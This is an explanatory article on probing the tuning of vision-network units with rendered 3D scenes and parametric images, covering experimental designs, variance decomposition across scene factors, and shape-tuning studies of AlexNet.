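# Rendered 3D scenes and parametrically controlled images for probing vision unit tuning

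## Rendered stimuli and tuning curves

A rendered image is a picture that a computer calculates from a description of a 3D scene, including the objects' shapes and surface materials, the positions of the lights and the direction of the camera. Researchers who study artificial vision show a trained neural network rendered images in which one thing varies, such as the angle of a chair or the position of a lamp, and record how the activity of the network's units changes. The method comes from neurophysiology, where experimenters have long shown bars and gratings to animals while recording from single cells.

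Vision models take an image as input and pass it through many layers of intermediate numbers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the image. A unit is one scalar response inside such a model, and its activation is the value it takes for a given image. The simplest unit is a neuron, which *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on generating images that excite parts of a network, defines as one filter's output at one position in the image. A channel is the same filter's output at all positions, so an experimenter has to take the average or the maximum to get a single number from it. A unit can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activations. Directions are worth including because it can be hard to tell what a single neuron is for. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Sparse autoencoders, which are small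 auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set, are one source of such directions.

### What photographs leave open

The quickest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the model and look at the ones with the highest activations. If they all show red cars on roads, the unit may respond to red, to cars or to roads. These properties occur together in the collection, so all three hypotheses predict much the same top images. Looking at more top images of the same sort does not remove this confound.

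In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks, but the researchers concluded that it detects curves, which clock faces contain. Part of their evidence came from weaker activations. One author sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and images of imperfect curves activated the neuron less than images of good ones. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) argues more generally for examining weaker activations as well as the strongest to spot confounds. It also cites a finding that learned directions can be confounded, since a direction that researchers fit to the concept "blue" may also partly encode "sky".

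Instead of using photographs, an algorithm can start from noise and adjust an image's pixels to maximise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* argues that this separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely correlates with the cause. This is useful, but the procedure generally yields one extreme example, which can still combine several properties. *Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) objects that optimising in pixel space entangles visual factors such as shape and lighting. If an optimised image contains something red and something car-like, it does little to show whether the unit responds to the colour, the car-like object or both.

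Suppose a unit responds to a photograph of a red car on a road. To tell whether it responds to the color, the car or the road, we would need images of a red car in a field, a grey car on the same road, and the road with no car, with everything else the same. Photographs rarely come in such sets.

### Tuning curves and where they come from

A scene factor is a scene property that the experimenter can set, such as pose, lighting, colour, background or object identity. A tuning curve plots a unit's response against the value of one scene factor while the experimenter holds the other factors fixed or averages over them. In their review *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, Virgili and Marre (2025) explain that a cell is selective for a feature if its tuning curve peaks at some value, and invariant to the feature if the curve is flat. Their example is a retinal cell that responds strongly to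 motion in one direction and hardly at all to motion in the opposite direction.

A unit is selective for a factor to the degree that its response changes with the factor's value, and invariant to the degree that it doesn't. A unit that responds to nothing in the experiment also has a flat curve, so invariance is only interesting in a unit that some of the stimuli excite. Many networks replace every negative activation with zero, which hides how close a silent neuron is to firing. Cammarata and colleagues' curve neuron is above zero in only 11% of cases across the photographs, so they looked at the values before this cut-off.

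For a rendered image the whole measurement fits in one line:

r(θ) = f(R(θ))

Here θ is the list of scene parameters, R is the renderer that turns them into an image, f is the function from an image to the unit's activation, and r is the response. Elumalai and colleagues use the same composition with a 3D shape in place of θ. To get a tuning curve for the object's angle, for example, the experimenter varies that entry of θ over its range and holds the rest at their baseline values. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) tested the idea that all classic tuning curves are slices through a higher-dimensional landscape. Because r can depend on every entry of θ, a slice through a different baseline may have a different shape.

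Neurophysiologists developed tuning curves using much simpler images, such as spots of light, moving bars and drifting gratings. Each has one or two parameters that the experimenter can vary smoothly. Oleskiw and colleagues (2014) recount how Hubel and Wiesel and their successors used such stimuli to establish local orientation and spatial frequency (the fineness of a pattern) as the basic dimensions of form in the primary visual cortex. In area V4, further along the visual pathway, others found cells selective for the length of bars, for concentric gratings and for curvature. Virgili and Marre point out that the approach is weak because the experimenter must guess which feature a cell encodes before testing it. Rendering has the same limit, since a tuning curve for lighting can be measured only if someone thinks to vary the light.

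The first attempts to bring the same control to whole objects used real ones. For NORB, ETH-80 and the RGB-D object dataset, researchers photographed objects as they rotated on a turntable, in some cases under changing light. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, call such collections difficult and costly to make and say they contain fewer object styles than the available collections of 3D models. The difference is large. From one database of 3D models, they took 1,261 chairs, 485 cars, 701 sofas, 258 beds and 191 toilets. The turntable datasets have the advantage of being photographs, whereas results on renders need separate evidence that they carry over to photographs.

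### From a mesh to an image

Most rendered stimuli start from a mesh, a surface made of triangles, stored as a list of corner points in space and a list of which three points form each triangle. The experimenter adds a material, which determines how the surface reflects light. Aubry and Russell used matte surfaces, either grey or of one uniform colour. The experimenter then chooses the position and settings of each light and the camera. If the experiment involves more than one object, the objects also need a shared reference orientation so that their angles can be compared. Aubry and Russell turned every model by hand until all of them stood upright and faced the same way.

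The renderer then computes a colour for every pixel, mainly by rasterisation or path tracing. Rasterisation works triangle by triangle. *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. The camera first transforms the mesh from world coordinates to view coordinates. The rasteriser then finds the triangles that cover each pixel and, in the traditional version, keeps only the nearest. A second program, the shader, computes the pixel's colour from the material and the lights. Rasterisation needs extra approximations for light that has bounced off other surfaces. Path tracing follows many randomly chosen light paths through the scene, including their bounces, and averages their contributions at each pixel. According to Blender's *Introduction* to its own rasterising engine, the path tracer will always be more physically accurate.

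Path tracing is accurate, but it uses random paths, so its images contain noise. Epic Games' *Path Tracer in Unreal Engine* describes reducing this noise with more samples per pixel, which takes longer, or with a denoiser, which is a neural network by default. In a tuning curve, leftover noise means that the same θ can give slightly different activations, while a denoising network puts a learned component between the scene and the stimulus. Experimenters can check for leftover noise by rendering a few scenes twice.

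Elumalai and colleagues show that a simple scene is enough to probe f, in their case a network that predicts the responses of macaque V4 neurons. They place one mesh at the origin, fix the camera above it, put a point light near the camera and use a uniform grey background. They match each image's mean and spread to those of the training images and scale it to a fixed overall magnitude before passing it to the model. They first rotate the object with the light fixed, then move the light over a half-dome with the object fixed.

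Changing one scene parameter can change several properties of the image. Rotating a car changes its outline and the number of pixels it covers, and moving a lamp changes brightness as well as shading. A unit with a peak in its pose curve may therefore be responding to the outline alone. Adding a stimulus that holds the suspect property constant can test this. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) describes such a test for solid shape, which pairs solid objects, rendered with shading and texture, with flat versions that have exactly the same outline. If a unit responds differently to the two, the outline can't be the reason.

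### What the different tools control

Game engines such as Unreal come with ready-made environments, and experimenters can choose from large markets of ready-made objects. They can set the object, its size and texture, the background, the camera and the lighting, and quickly get a fairly realistic picture. Meta's *PUG* (2023), a family of image datasets made with Unreal, reports about one second per 512 by 512 pixel image on one graphics processor. The speed comes from approximation. By default, Unreal computes bounced light with a system called Lumen. Wright and Narkowicz, in *Unreal Engine 5 goes all-in on dynamic global illumination with Lumen*, describe it as fully dynamic, meaning that the lighting follows changes in the scene. Unreal also has a path tracer, so choosing the engine does not determine the rendering method.

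Modelling software such as Blender is better suited to experiments in which the experimenter wants to build the shapes as well as arrange them. The V4 comparison of solid and flat shapes used Blender. According to Blender's *Introduction* to rendering, its rasteriser and path tracer share cameras, lights and materials, though each supports some features that the other lacks. An experimenter can therefore render much the same scene with both and check whether a tuning curve depends on the renderer.

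PyTorch3D is a differentiable renderer: besides the image it gives the gradient of the image with respect to the scene parameters, that is, how each pixel would change if a parameter changed slightly. Ordinary rasterisation gives no usable gradient, because a pixel jumps from one colour to another when the edge of a triangle crosses it, and between jumps small movements of the edge have no effect on it. Ravi and colleagues smooth the jump. Each pixel blends the colours of its K nearest triangles, and a triangle's influence fades towards its boundary according to

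p = 1 / (1 + exp(d/σ))

where d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's boundary in the image plane, negative inside the triangle, and σ sets how gradual the fading is. With a gradient for R and another for f, an experimenter can search for the scene that excites a unit most, and Elumalai and colleagues do this by deforming the mesh. Ravi and colleagues note that differentiable ray tracers give more photorealistic images at a higher computing cost. The scene can also move. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) uses PyTorch3D to render objects approaching a simulated fruit fly, at 100 frames per second, on courses that either hit the fly or narrowly miss.

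Some questions can be studied with flat images. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves directly, with orientation and curvature as parameters, because photographs of curves aren't labelled with either. Aubry and Russell used plain colours, coloured squares on coloured backgrounds, and a small black rectangle of constant area in 36 positions and 12 aspect ratios. Parametric images like these give exact control over the image, which 3D scenes do not. But flat images can't be used to study viewpoint or the direction of light, and they look nothing like the photographs the models were trained on.

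### Two designs and their cost

In a one-factor-at-a-time design the experimenter chooses a baseline scene and varies each factor from it while all the others stay at their baseline values. In a full factorial design the experimenter renders every combination of the chosen values. Image counts add up in the first and multiply in the second. Aubry and Russell's sampling gives realistic numbers: 36 angles of rotation, 36 light positions, 40 sizes, 36 positions in the image and 125 colours. For a single object, with the baseline as one of the values of each factor, the counts grow like this:

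| Factors varied | One factor at a time | Full factorial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rotation | 36 | 36 |
| + light position | 71 | 1,296 |
| + size | 110 | 51,840 |
| + position in the image | 145 | 1,866,240 |
| + colour | 269 | 233,280,000 |

Rendering the last grid would take about six weeks at *PUG*'s rate of one second per image and with the 64 graphics processors used for *PUG*. Rendering it for all 1,261 chairs would take about 146 years. A simpler renderer is much faster, but it would still have to produce the same number of images.

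Varying one factor at a time cannot detect interactions, which are the parts of a response that depend on a combination of factors and are not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a unit responds only to a red car on a road, and the baseline is a grey car on grass. Varying one factor at a time gives three images: the baseline, a red car on grass and a grey car on a road. The unit does not respond to any of them, so both tuning curves are flat, and the experimenter would wrongly report that the unit is invariant to colour and to background. The full factorial design also includes the fourth image, a red car on a road, which excites the unit.

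In practice, researchers use a smaller grid. One of the *PUG* datasets renders every combination but takes only three or four values for most factors (70 animals × 64 backgrounds × 3 sizes × 4 textures × 4 camera orientations, or 215,040 images). Such coarse sampling is risky where tuning is narrow. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely perceptible changes in a drawn curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and a coarse grid would miss such changes. The alternative is to sample densely but cross fewer factors. Aubry and Russell analyse collections that vary along two factors, such as style and viewpoint. Their chair collection, with 36 angles, has 45,396 images.

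## Splitting a network's response among scene factors

A full factorial set of renders gives one response for every combination of factor values, which is too many numbers to read directly even with two factors. In 2015 Aubry and Russell reduced them to a few percentages using a form of analysis of variance, a standard tool for designed experiments. The percentages measure how much of the variation in a network's responses is due to each factor alone and how much is due to combinations of factors.

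### From responses to shares

The method is easiest to follow for a single unit. As before, r(θ) is its response to a scene, with θ now written as (θ₁, …, θ_N), one entry per factor. Subtracting the unit's mean response over the whole set gives the centred response c(θ). Then, for each value t of factor k, average the centred responses over all the images with that value:

m_k(t) = average of c(θ) over all images with θ_k = t

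This is the marginal response to factor k. Plotted against t, it is a tuning curve averaged over the other factors and shifted so that its mean is zero. Whatever the marginal responses leave unexplained is the residual:

e(θ) = c(θ) − m₁(θ₁) − … − m_N(θ_N)

The variance of the response is the sum of the variances of these parts:

Var(r) = Var(m₁) + … + Var(m_N) + Var(e)

Dividing each term on the right by Var(r) gives the shares, which sum to 100%.

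Variances add up like this only if the parts are uncorrelated, which the full factorial design guarantees. Every value of factor 1 occurs equally often with every value of factor 2, so the average of m₁ × m₂ over the set is the average of m₁ times the average of m₂, both of which are zero. Among the images with a particular value t of factor 1, c averages m₁(t). The other marginal responses average zero, because those images contain all values of the other factors equally often. The residual therefore averages m₁(t) − m₁(t) = 0 at every t, so it is uncorrelated with m₁.

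With two factors, the residual is exactly their interaction. With three or more, it combines the interactions of all pairs, triples and so on. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, separate these interactions. They isolate the interaction of two factors by averaging over all the others, then subtracting the mean and the two marginal responses. They use terms from sensitivity analysis, the field that studies how a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs. A factor's own share is its first-order Sobol index, and its total Sobol index adds the shares of all interactions that involve it.

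Aubry and Russell apply the formula to whole layers, where each response is a vector and the layer's variance is the sum of the variances of its units. A factor's share of the layer's variance is therefore the average of its shares in the individual units, weighted by each unit's variance.

### A mug in a kitchen

Suppose a unit responds 10 to a mug in a kitchen and 0 to a mug in a field, a ball in a kitchen and a ball in a field. The mean response is 2.5, and the method splits the four responses like this:

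| Scene | Response | Mean | Object | Background | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mug in kitchen | 10 | 2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Mug in field | 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Ball in kitchen | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Ball in field | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

The total variance is (7.5² + 2.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) / 4 = 18.75. Object, background and interaction each have a variance of 2.5² = 6.25, or a third of the total.

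When the starting scene is the ball in the field, changing one factor at a time gives two flat curves, as with the red car on a road. When it is the mug in the kitchen, either change takes the response from 10 to 0, so the unit seems to depend entirely on both factors. When it is the ball in the kitchen, only the object seems to matter.

Variance shares from the full design can also be misread. This unit responds to only one combination, yet the separate factors account for two thirds of its variance. The object share is 33% because the unit responds more to mugs than to balls on average, but this does not mean that it responds to mugs wherever they are.

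The size of the interaction also depends on whether the experimenter measures the unit's value before or after the network replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the value before this step is −10, plus 10 if there is a mug and plus 10 if there is a kitchen. The four scenes then give 10, 0, 0 and −10, which is a sum of two separate effects with no interaction. Replacing −10 with 0 produces exactly the responses in the table. An experimenter who recorded the earlier values, starting from the ball in the field, would see that changing either the object or the setting raises the value by 10.

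### The case against a single baseline

Researchers in sensitivity analysis have long studied the choice between the two designs, though their model may be a climate simulation instead of a neural network. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) proves geometrically that varying one factor at a time is inefficient, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) restates the proof. If every factor is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a cube with one dimension per factor. Starting at the centre and moving one factor at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the points lie inside the sphere that just touches the faces. This sphere fills about half the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25% of it in ten, and the design covers only a cross inside the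 sphere.

The geometry does not show how much the response changes in the large part of the space that the design misses. If a unit's response were a sum of separate effects, the cross would be enough, since each curve would have the same shape from any baseline. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a plain-language account of Saltelli's work, accepts the method only for linear models, giving the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive for particular combinations of inputs. Vision networks are not linear, so an experimenter would have to show that the interactions are small before relying on one baseline.

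Changing one factor at a time still has the advantage of being easy to interpret, which Saltelli and colleagues list among the reasons modellers keep doing it. If only one input changed, the change in the output must come from that input. For example, if two renders differ only in the lamp and the unit's response differs, the unit is sensitive to the lamp in that scene. However, a flat curve measured from a single baseline doesn't show that the unit is invariant to the factor.

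Varying one factor at a time from many baseline scenes is a compromise between using a single baseline and rendering a full grid of factor combinations. Grant, Kohli and van Gerven (2016), in *Deep Disentangled Representations for Volumetric Reconstruction*, did this with rendered faces and a network that reconstructs their 3D shape. Within each batch of images, they varied shape, pose or lighting while holding the other two constant, then compared the spread of activations at each layer. Pose produced the largest spread in the input images, but shape produced the largest spread from the second convolutional layer onwards. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, took 100 base scenes and made 10 variants of each for object pose, background, lighting and camera viewpoint. This took 4,000 images, whereas crossing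 ten values of all four factors in every base scene would have taken a million.

In the mug example, the variance across the two objects is 25 with the kitchen fixed, where the responses are 10 and 0, and 0 with the field fixed. The average over the two baselines is 12.5, which is the object's own 6.25 plus the interaction's 6.25. In general, if the baselines sample the other factors evenly, the average variance is the numerator of the total Sobol index. Averaging over baselines therefore captures the interaction but counts it twice, once for the object and once for the background. The averages for object and background sum to 25, more than the total variance of 18.75, so they can't be shares of it.

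Another way to use fewer images is to spread samples over the whole space and fit a simpler function to the responses. In *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's car factories. They photographed an emblem under 100 combinations of brightness and rotation, fitted a polynomial to the classifier's output, and calculated the shares from its coefficients. Brightness accounted for 22.9%, rotation for 36.8% and their interaction for 40.3%. The fit had a relative error of 0.23 and the researchers describe their results as preliminary, so the ranking is uncertain. But if the interaction is close to that size, separate curves for brightness and rotation would describe this classifier badly.

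### What the shares were in 2015

Aubry and Russell studied three networks that are now of historical interest. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs. Places has the same architecture but was trained on images of scenes. The third, which they call VGG, is an object classifier from Oxford with a different architecture. In each network, they recorded the responses of pool5, the last layer of the convolutional part, and of the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7.

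The chairs, cars, sofas, beds and toilets came from the ModelNet database. Each experiment crossed only one factor with style, meaning which particular chair or car the image shows, so no experiment could detect an interaction between, say, rotation and lighting. The rotation experiment used 36 angles with the camera raised by 10 degrees, and the other experiments always showed the object from the front.

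The viewpoint figures below average three such experiments, on rotation, position in the image and size, over all five categories.

| Network | Part of the variance | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| | Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| | Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |
| Places | Viewpoint | 26.8% | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| | Style | 26.8% | 39.1% | 49.4% |
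| | Residual | 46.8% | 39.5% | 32.9% |
| VGG | Viewpoint | 21.2% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| | Style | 26.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| | Residual | 52.4% | 39.3% | 31.5% |

In all three networks, the viewpoint share falls with depth and the style share rises. This fits the idea that later layers of a classifier become less sensitive to viewpoint. But the viewpoint share would also fall if the variance from viewpoint stayed the same while the variance from style grew. When Aubry and Russell tested photographs of chairs, they also recovered orientation less accurately from the later layers, which makes it more likely that these layers lose some information about viewpoint.

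The residual is the largest of the three parts at pool5 in every network. Aubry and Russell emphasise that it shrinks with depth and conclude that a sum of separate features often approximates the responses, especially in higher layers. But even at fc7, about a third of the variance depends on the combination of style and viewpoint, so the rotation curve for one chair is a poor predictor of the curve for another.

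Rotation's share of the variance does not show which angles produce similar responses in a layer, but a plot of the marginal responses does. Aubry and Russell plotted these responses along the directions in which they vary most. They found that AlexNet's pool5 places left-facing cars near right-facing cars but keeps left-facing and right-facing chairs apart. By fc6, the left-facing and right-facing views largely coincide for both categories.

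The pattern was different for colour, which accounted for a larger share of the fc7 response in Places than in AlexNet or VGG. The shares for object colour were 34.9% in Places, 24.0% in AlexNet and 25.0% in VGG. The gap was wider for background colour, at 35.1%, 14.4% and 14.3% respectively. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object. The comparison of Places with AlexNet gives this some support, since the two share an architecture but were trained on different data, although it includes only one network trained on each dataset.

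### Flat squares against rendered objects

Aubry and Russell also measured colour with much simpler pictures, a square of one colour on a background of another, with the square half the size of the image. The results at fc7 look quite different from those for rendered objects:

| Network | Colour of flat square | Colour around it | Colour of rendered object | Colour behind it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
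| Places | 13.4% | 51.1% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| AlexNet | 19.2% | 39.9% | 24.0% | 14.4% |
| VGG | 20.2% | 36.9% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

With flat squares, the background outweighs the foreground by two to one in AlexNet, but with rendered objects the foreground has the larger share. The flat experiment varied both colours together, whereas the rendered shares come from separate experiments that each crossed one colour with style, so their denominators differ. Dividing each rendered colour's share by the style share from the same experiment gives 0.46 for the object and 0.23 for the background, so the object still leads by about two to one if style produces a similar variance in both experiments.

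The chair has a shape that the network learned to recognise, while the flat square does not. The render also adds shading to the object's colour, and the foreground may fill a different share of the image in the two stimuli. The experiments don't show which of these differences caused the reversal, but they do show that whether AlexNet responds more to object colour or background colour depends on the stimulus.

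Other findings are more consistent across the two kinds of picture. With both, background colour has a larger share in Places than in AlexNet and VGG. The results for position also agree between flat stimuli and renders. When Aubry and Russell moved a small black rectangle and changed its proportions, position's share in AlexNet fell from 49.8% at pool5 to 33.9% at fc7, while the share for proportions rose from 9.5% to 37.0%. Comparing networks or layers on the same images seems safer than comparing two factors.

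### The range of each factor

The range of values the experimenter chooses for each factor affects every share. Aubry and Russell state that the shares do not depend on the relative sampling of the factors, which they checked by changing the number of samples. This holds for how densely a range is sampled, since 36 and 120 angles around the same circle give nearly the same averages, but not for the range itself. Suppose a response rises linearly with the height of a lamp and the size of an object, and each factor has a share of 50%. Doubling the range of lamp heights quadruples the variance due to lamp height, so the shares become 80% and 20%.

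Testing more values of each factor can change the interaction share just as much. If we test the unit that responds only to a mug in a kitchen with ten objects and ten backgrounds instead of two of each, the object and background shares each drop from 33% to 9%, and the interaction share rises to 82%. The unit is the same, but most of the images now contain neither a mug nor a kitchen.

Saltelli and colleagues consider it a merit for a sensitivity measure to reflect the range and distribution of the inputs, because in their field both describe real uncertainty about the world. Experimenters who render their images usually have no such distribution to use. The 125 colours in Aubry and Russell's experiments form a regular grid over all mixtures of red, green and blue, including bright greens that few sofas have. The share of a network's response attributed to colour therefore means little unless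 the range of colours is reported with it.

The grid also makes mugs in fields as common as mugs in kitchens. Leaving out the strange combinations, or weighting each combination by how often it occurs in photographs, would correlate object with background, and the variances of the parts would no longer sum to the total variance. Kharyuk and colleagues describe two remedies. One adds terms for the covariance between the parts. The other uses Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter the calculation and always sum to the total variance. Either remedy gives a description closer to ordinary images but brings back some of the confounding that the grid removed.

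### The same averaging on current encoders

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same decomposition to much newer models, mostly to test how well they handle unfamiliar combinations of factors. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a linear classifier can handle all unseen combinations only if the model's output, its embedding, is a sum of one vector per factor, which means the residual described above is zero. The proof assumes that each factor has two values and that retraining the classifier on other combinations doesn't change its predictions.

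Uselis and colleagues then measured how close real models come, using three factorial image sets, one of them from *PUG*. Their score, R², is one minus the residual's share of the variance, and it lay between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. About half the variance thus depends on combinations. This share is not comparable with AlexNet's 35% and doesn't show that interactions have grown, because they first kept only the directions that their classifiers use and then rescaled them so that no small group of directions dominates. Models with a higher score also did better on combinations absent from the classifiers' training data. This is only a correlation across models, but it gives the residual a practical meaning that it lacked in 2015.

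The averaging step needs the full design here as well. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), which credits the step to Trager and colleagues (2023), derives how the averaged vectors relate to the true ones when the embedding is additive. The derivation holds only for averages over the complete set of combinations. Additivity also holds to some degree for less controlled pictures. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) tests it on 625 images from an image generator, with five types of object and five patterns. The sum of the separate vectors identified the right image among all 625 in 54% of cases, compared with 0.16% by chance.

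In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) made 300,000 composite images by pasting objects from photographs onto unrelated backgrounds. They compared the embedding of each composite with the sum of the separate embeddings of the object and background, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Among models of similar design, the score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 for a supervised ImageNet classifier and 0.66 for DINOv2.

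These numbers measure something different from R², so they can't be read as much better than an R² of 0.5. Zaazou and Thomas do not centre the embeddings, and they note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of directions. If any two embeddings had a cosine of 0.6, an unrelated image would score 0.67 by their formula. Aubry and Russell's first step matters because centring removes this common direction. Without it, differences between models in the cosine score may partly reflect how narrow each model's cone is.

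Zaazou and Thomas also used the marginal response. They averaged an object's embedding over many random backgrounds and trained the model to produce that average whatever the background. Because they sampled the backgrounds at random, they didn't need a full grid, and the remaining variance from the background fell in proportion to one over the number of backgrounds. On a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water, the retrained models classified even the worst-performing group with over 90% accuracy, although every bird in the classifier's training data appeared on its usual background.

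### What a layer's share leaves out

Two layers can have the same shares even if their units respond differently. For example, the shares can be 50% for the object and 50% for the background when half the units respond only to the object and half only to the background, or when every unit responds equally to both.

Lindsey and Issa distinguish invariance, where a factor causes little variance, from factorization, where it causes variance in directions that other factors don't use. They show that the difference matters for reading information out of a population of units. They rotated responses recorded from two macaque visual areas so that differences between objects overlapped more with the variation within each object class. This left the proportions of variance unchanged, but a decoder identified the objects much less accurately. In artificial networks, training increased factorization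 for all four of their scene factors. It usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to object pose and viewpoint. A small share of variance for pose is therefore only one way a network can keep pose from interfering with recognition.

Kharyuk and colleagues calculated the indices for individual units in three older classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They altered photographs instead of rendering scenes, applying several changes at once, such as erasing a rectangle, shifting the hue or blurring a patch. Some changes affected a whole layer and others only certain units. One channel late in VGG11, for example, was very sensitive to erasing. For some units, the blurred patch had a very low first-order index but a clearly higher total index, so the blur acted mainly in combination with other changes. The units most sensitive to a single change were not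 in general those with the highest variance. Because a layer's share weights each unit by its variance, a specialised unit whose response varies little can have almost no effect on that share.

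## Tuning curves of single units

Researchers often name a unit after the photographs that excite it most, such as "left-facing dog head". A tuning curve can test such a name once the experimenter has worked out what shape the curve should have if the name is right. Shares of a layer's variance can't confirm the name, because one unit hardly affects them.

### What "left-facing dog head" predicts

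Suppose an experimenter varies the azimuth of a dog's head mesh, the angle of rotation about the vertical axis. The head faces the camera at 0°, the left edge of the picture at −90° and the right edge at +90°. If the unit detects left-facing dog heads, its response should peak near −90° and be low at +90°. With the head at −90°, changing the fur colour or moving the lamp should have little effect. Other breeds should give a similar curve, and the heads of other animals should excite the unit much less.

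The experimenter has to measure the curves for fur and light with the head facing left, because a unit that does not respond to right-facing heads would give flat curves if the head faced right.

The name doesn't specify how wide the peak should be. A unit fits the name whether its response drops to half the maximum at 15° or at 70° from the profile view. It is therefore best to set limits before measuring, such as requiring the response at the right profile to be below a fifth of the maximum. Otherwise almost any curve with a bump on the left will seem to support the name.

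| Measured result | What follows for the name |
|---|---|
| One peak near −90° for many breeds, little change with fur colour or light | Supported |
| The same peak, but only for brown fur | Narrowed to "left-facing brown dog head" |
| The same peak for cats and horses | Too narrow: "left-facing animal head" fits better |
| Equal peaks at −90° and +90° | "Left-facing" is refuted: "dog head in profile" fits better |
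| An equal response to a flat black silhouette of the head | The outline is enough to excite the unit |
| The peak moves when the lamp moves | Refuted as it stands: the unit may respond to a pattern of shading |
| No response at any angle | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because the unit does respond to photographs of dogs facing left, which is how it got its name. The render may lack something the photographs have, such as realistic fur.

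Even a perfect set of tuning curves can't show that a unit responds only to the feature being tested. In their study of curve-detecting neurons, Cammarata and colleagues separate three claims: that curves cause the response, that many kinds of curve do so, and that nothing else does. Renders of dog heads can test the equivalents of the first two claims but not the third, because the unit may also respond to something that nobody rendered, such as car bodies.

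### Simple shapes from monkey experiments

Neurophysiologists had already measured tuning curves in area V4 of the macaque brain, where many neurons respond to a particular bend at a particular place on an object's outline. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed AlexNet the 362 images from one of these monkey experiments. The images are white shapes on black, made from 51 closed outlines at up to eight rotations each. AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but most are copies that differ only in image position, which left 22,096 distinct units to test.

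They described each unit by the product of two bell-shaped tuning curves:

g(c, a) = exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²)

Here c is the curvature of a piece of the outline (negative for a dent, positive for a bulge or point), and a is the direction of that piece from the centre of the shape. Fitting the model gives the unit's preferred curvature μ_c, its preferred direction μ_a and the widths of the two curves. The model describes the unit well if its predicted responses correlate with the measured ones.

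For one unit in the second convolutional layer, Conv2-113, the correlation was 0.78. Its fitted values correspond to a sharp point at the upper left. The eight shapes that excited the unit most all had such a point, unlike the eight that excited it least. Chance cannot explain fits like this, because when Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units had a correlation below 0.07. Training also matters, since only about 14% of units in a copy of the network with random weights had a correlation above 0.5.

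Two further tests nevertheless showed that the description of Conv2-113 was wrong. In the first, the researchers moved the shapes, which were about 32 pixels across. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses had almost no correlation with those to centred shapes, which means it was responding about as strongly to different shapes.

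In the second test, they searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that excited the unit most, and found lines at one orientation. These lines could belong to a surface texture or to the edge of an object. The unit responded to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left because the long edges running towards the point also have this orientation. A preference for sharp points at the upper left would explain the responses to the centred shapes but not to the photographs.

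Descriptions of tuning were more reliable deeper in the network. According to the fit, one unit in fc7 preferred shapes with a dent near the top, and this preference barely changed as the shapes moved. On a scale where 1 means perfectly correlated responses at different positions, the unit scored about 0.9, compared with 0.7 for Conv2-113. The photographs that excited it most showed starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears, which is consistent with a preference for a dent between two points.

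One objection in the published reviews of *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* is that tolerance to position is no surprise in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. Results from the untrained copy partly answer this objection. It had the same design, but units in its fully connected layers very rarely reached the median score of the trained ones, so convolution alone doesn't produce the tolerance found in those layers.

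The deep units still responded much more to photographs than to shapes. Pospisil and colleagues compared the responses of the ten units in each layer that best combined a good fit with tolerance to position. In fc6 and fc7, the best photograph produced four to five times the response of the best shape, and in the output layer more than eight times. In the second to fourth convolutional layers, it produced only about twice the response. A curve measured with plain shapes therefore covers only the lower part of a deep unit's response range, and properties such as texture and colour probably account for much of the rest. Another 13% of all units didn't respond to any of the shapes, so this experiment gives no tuning curves for them.

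### Curves, angles and cups

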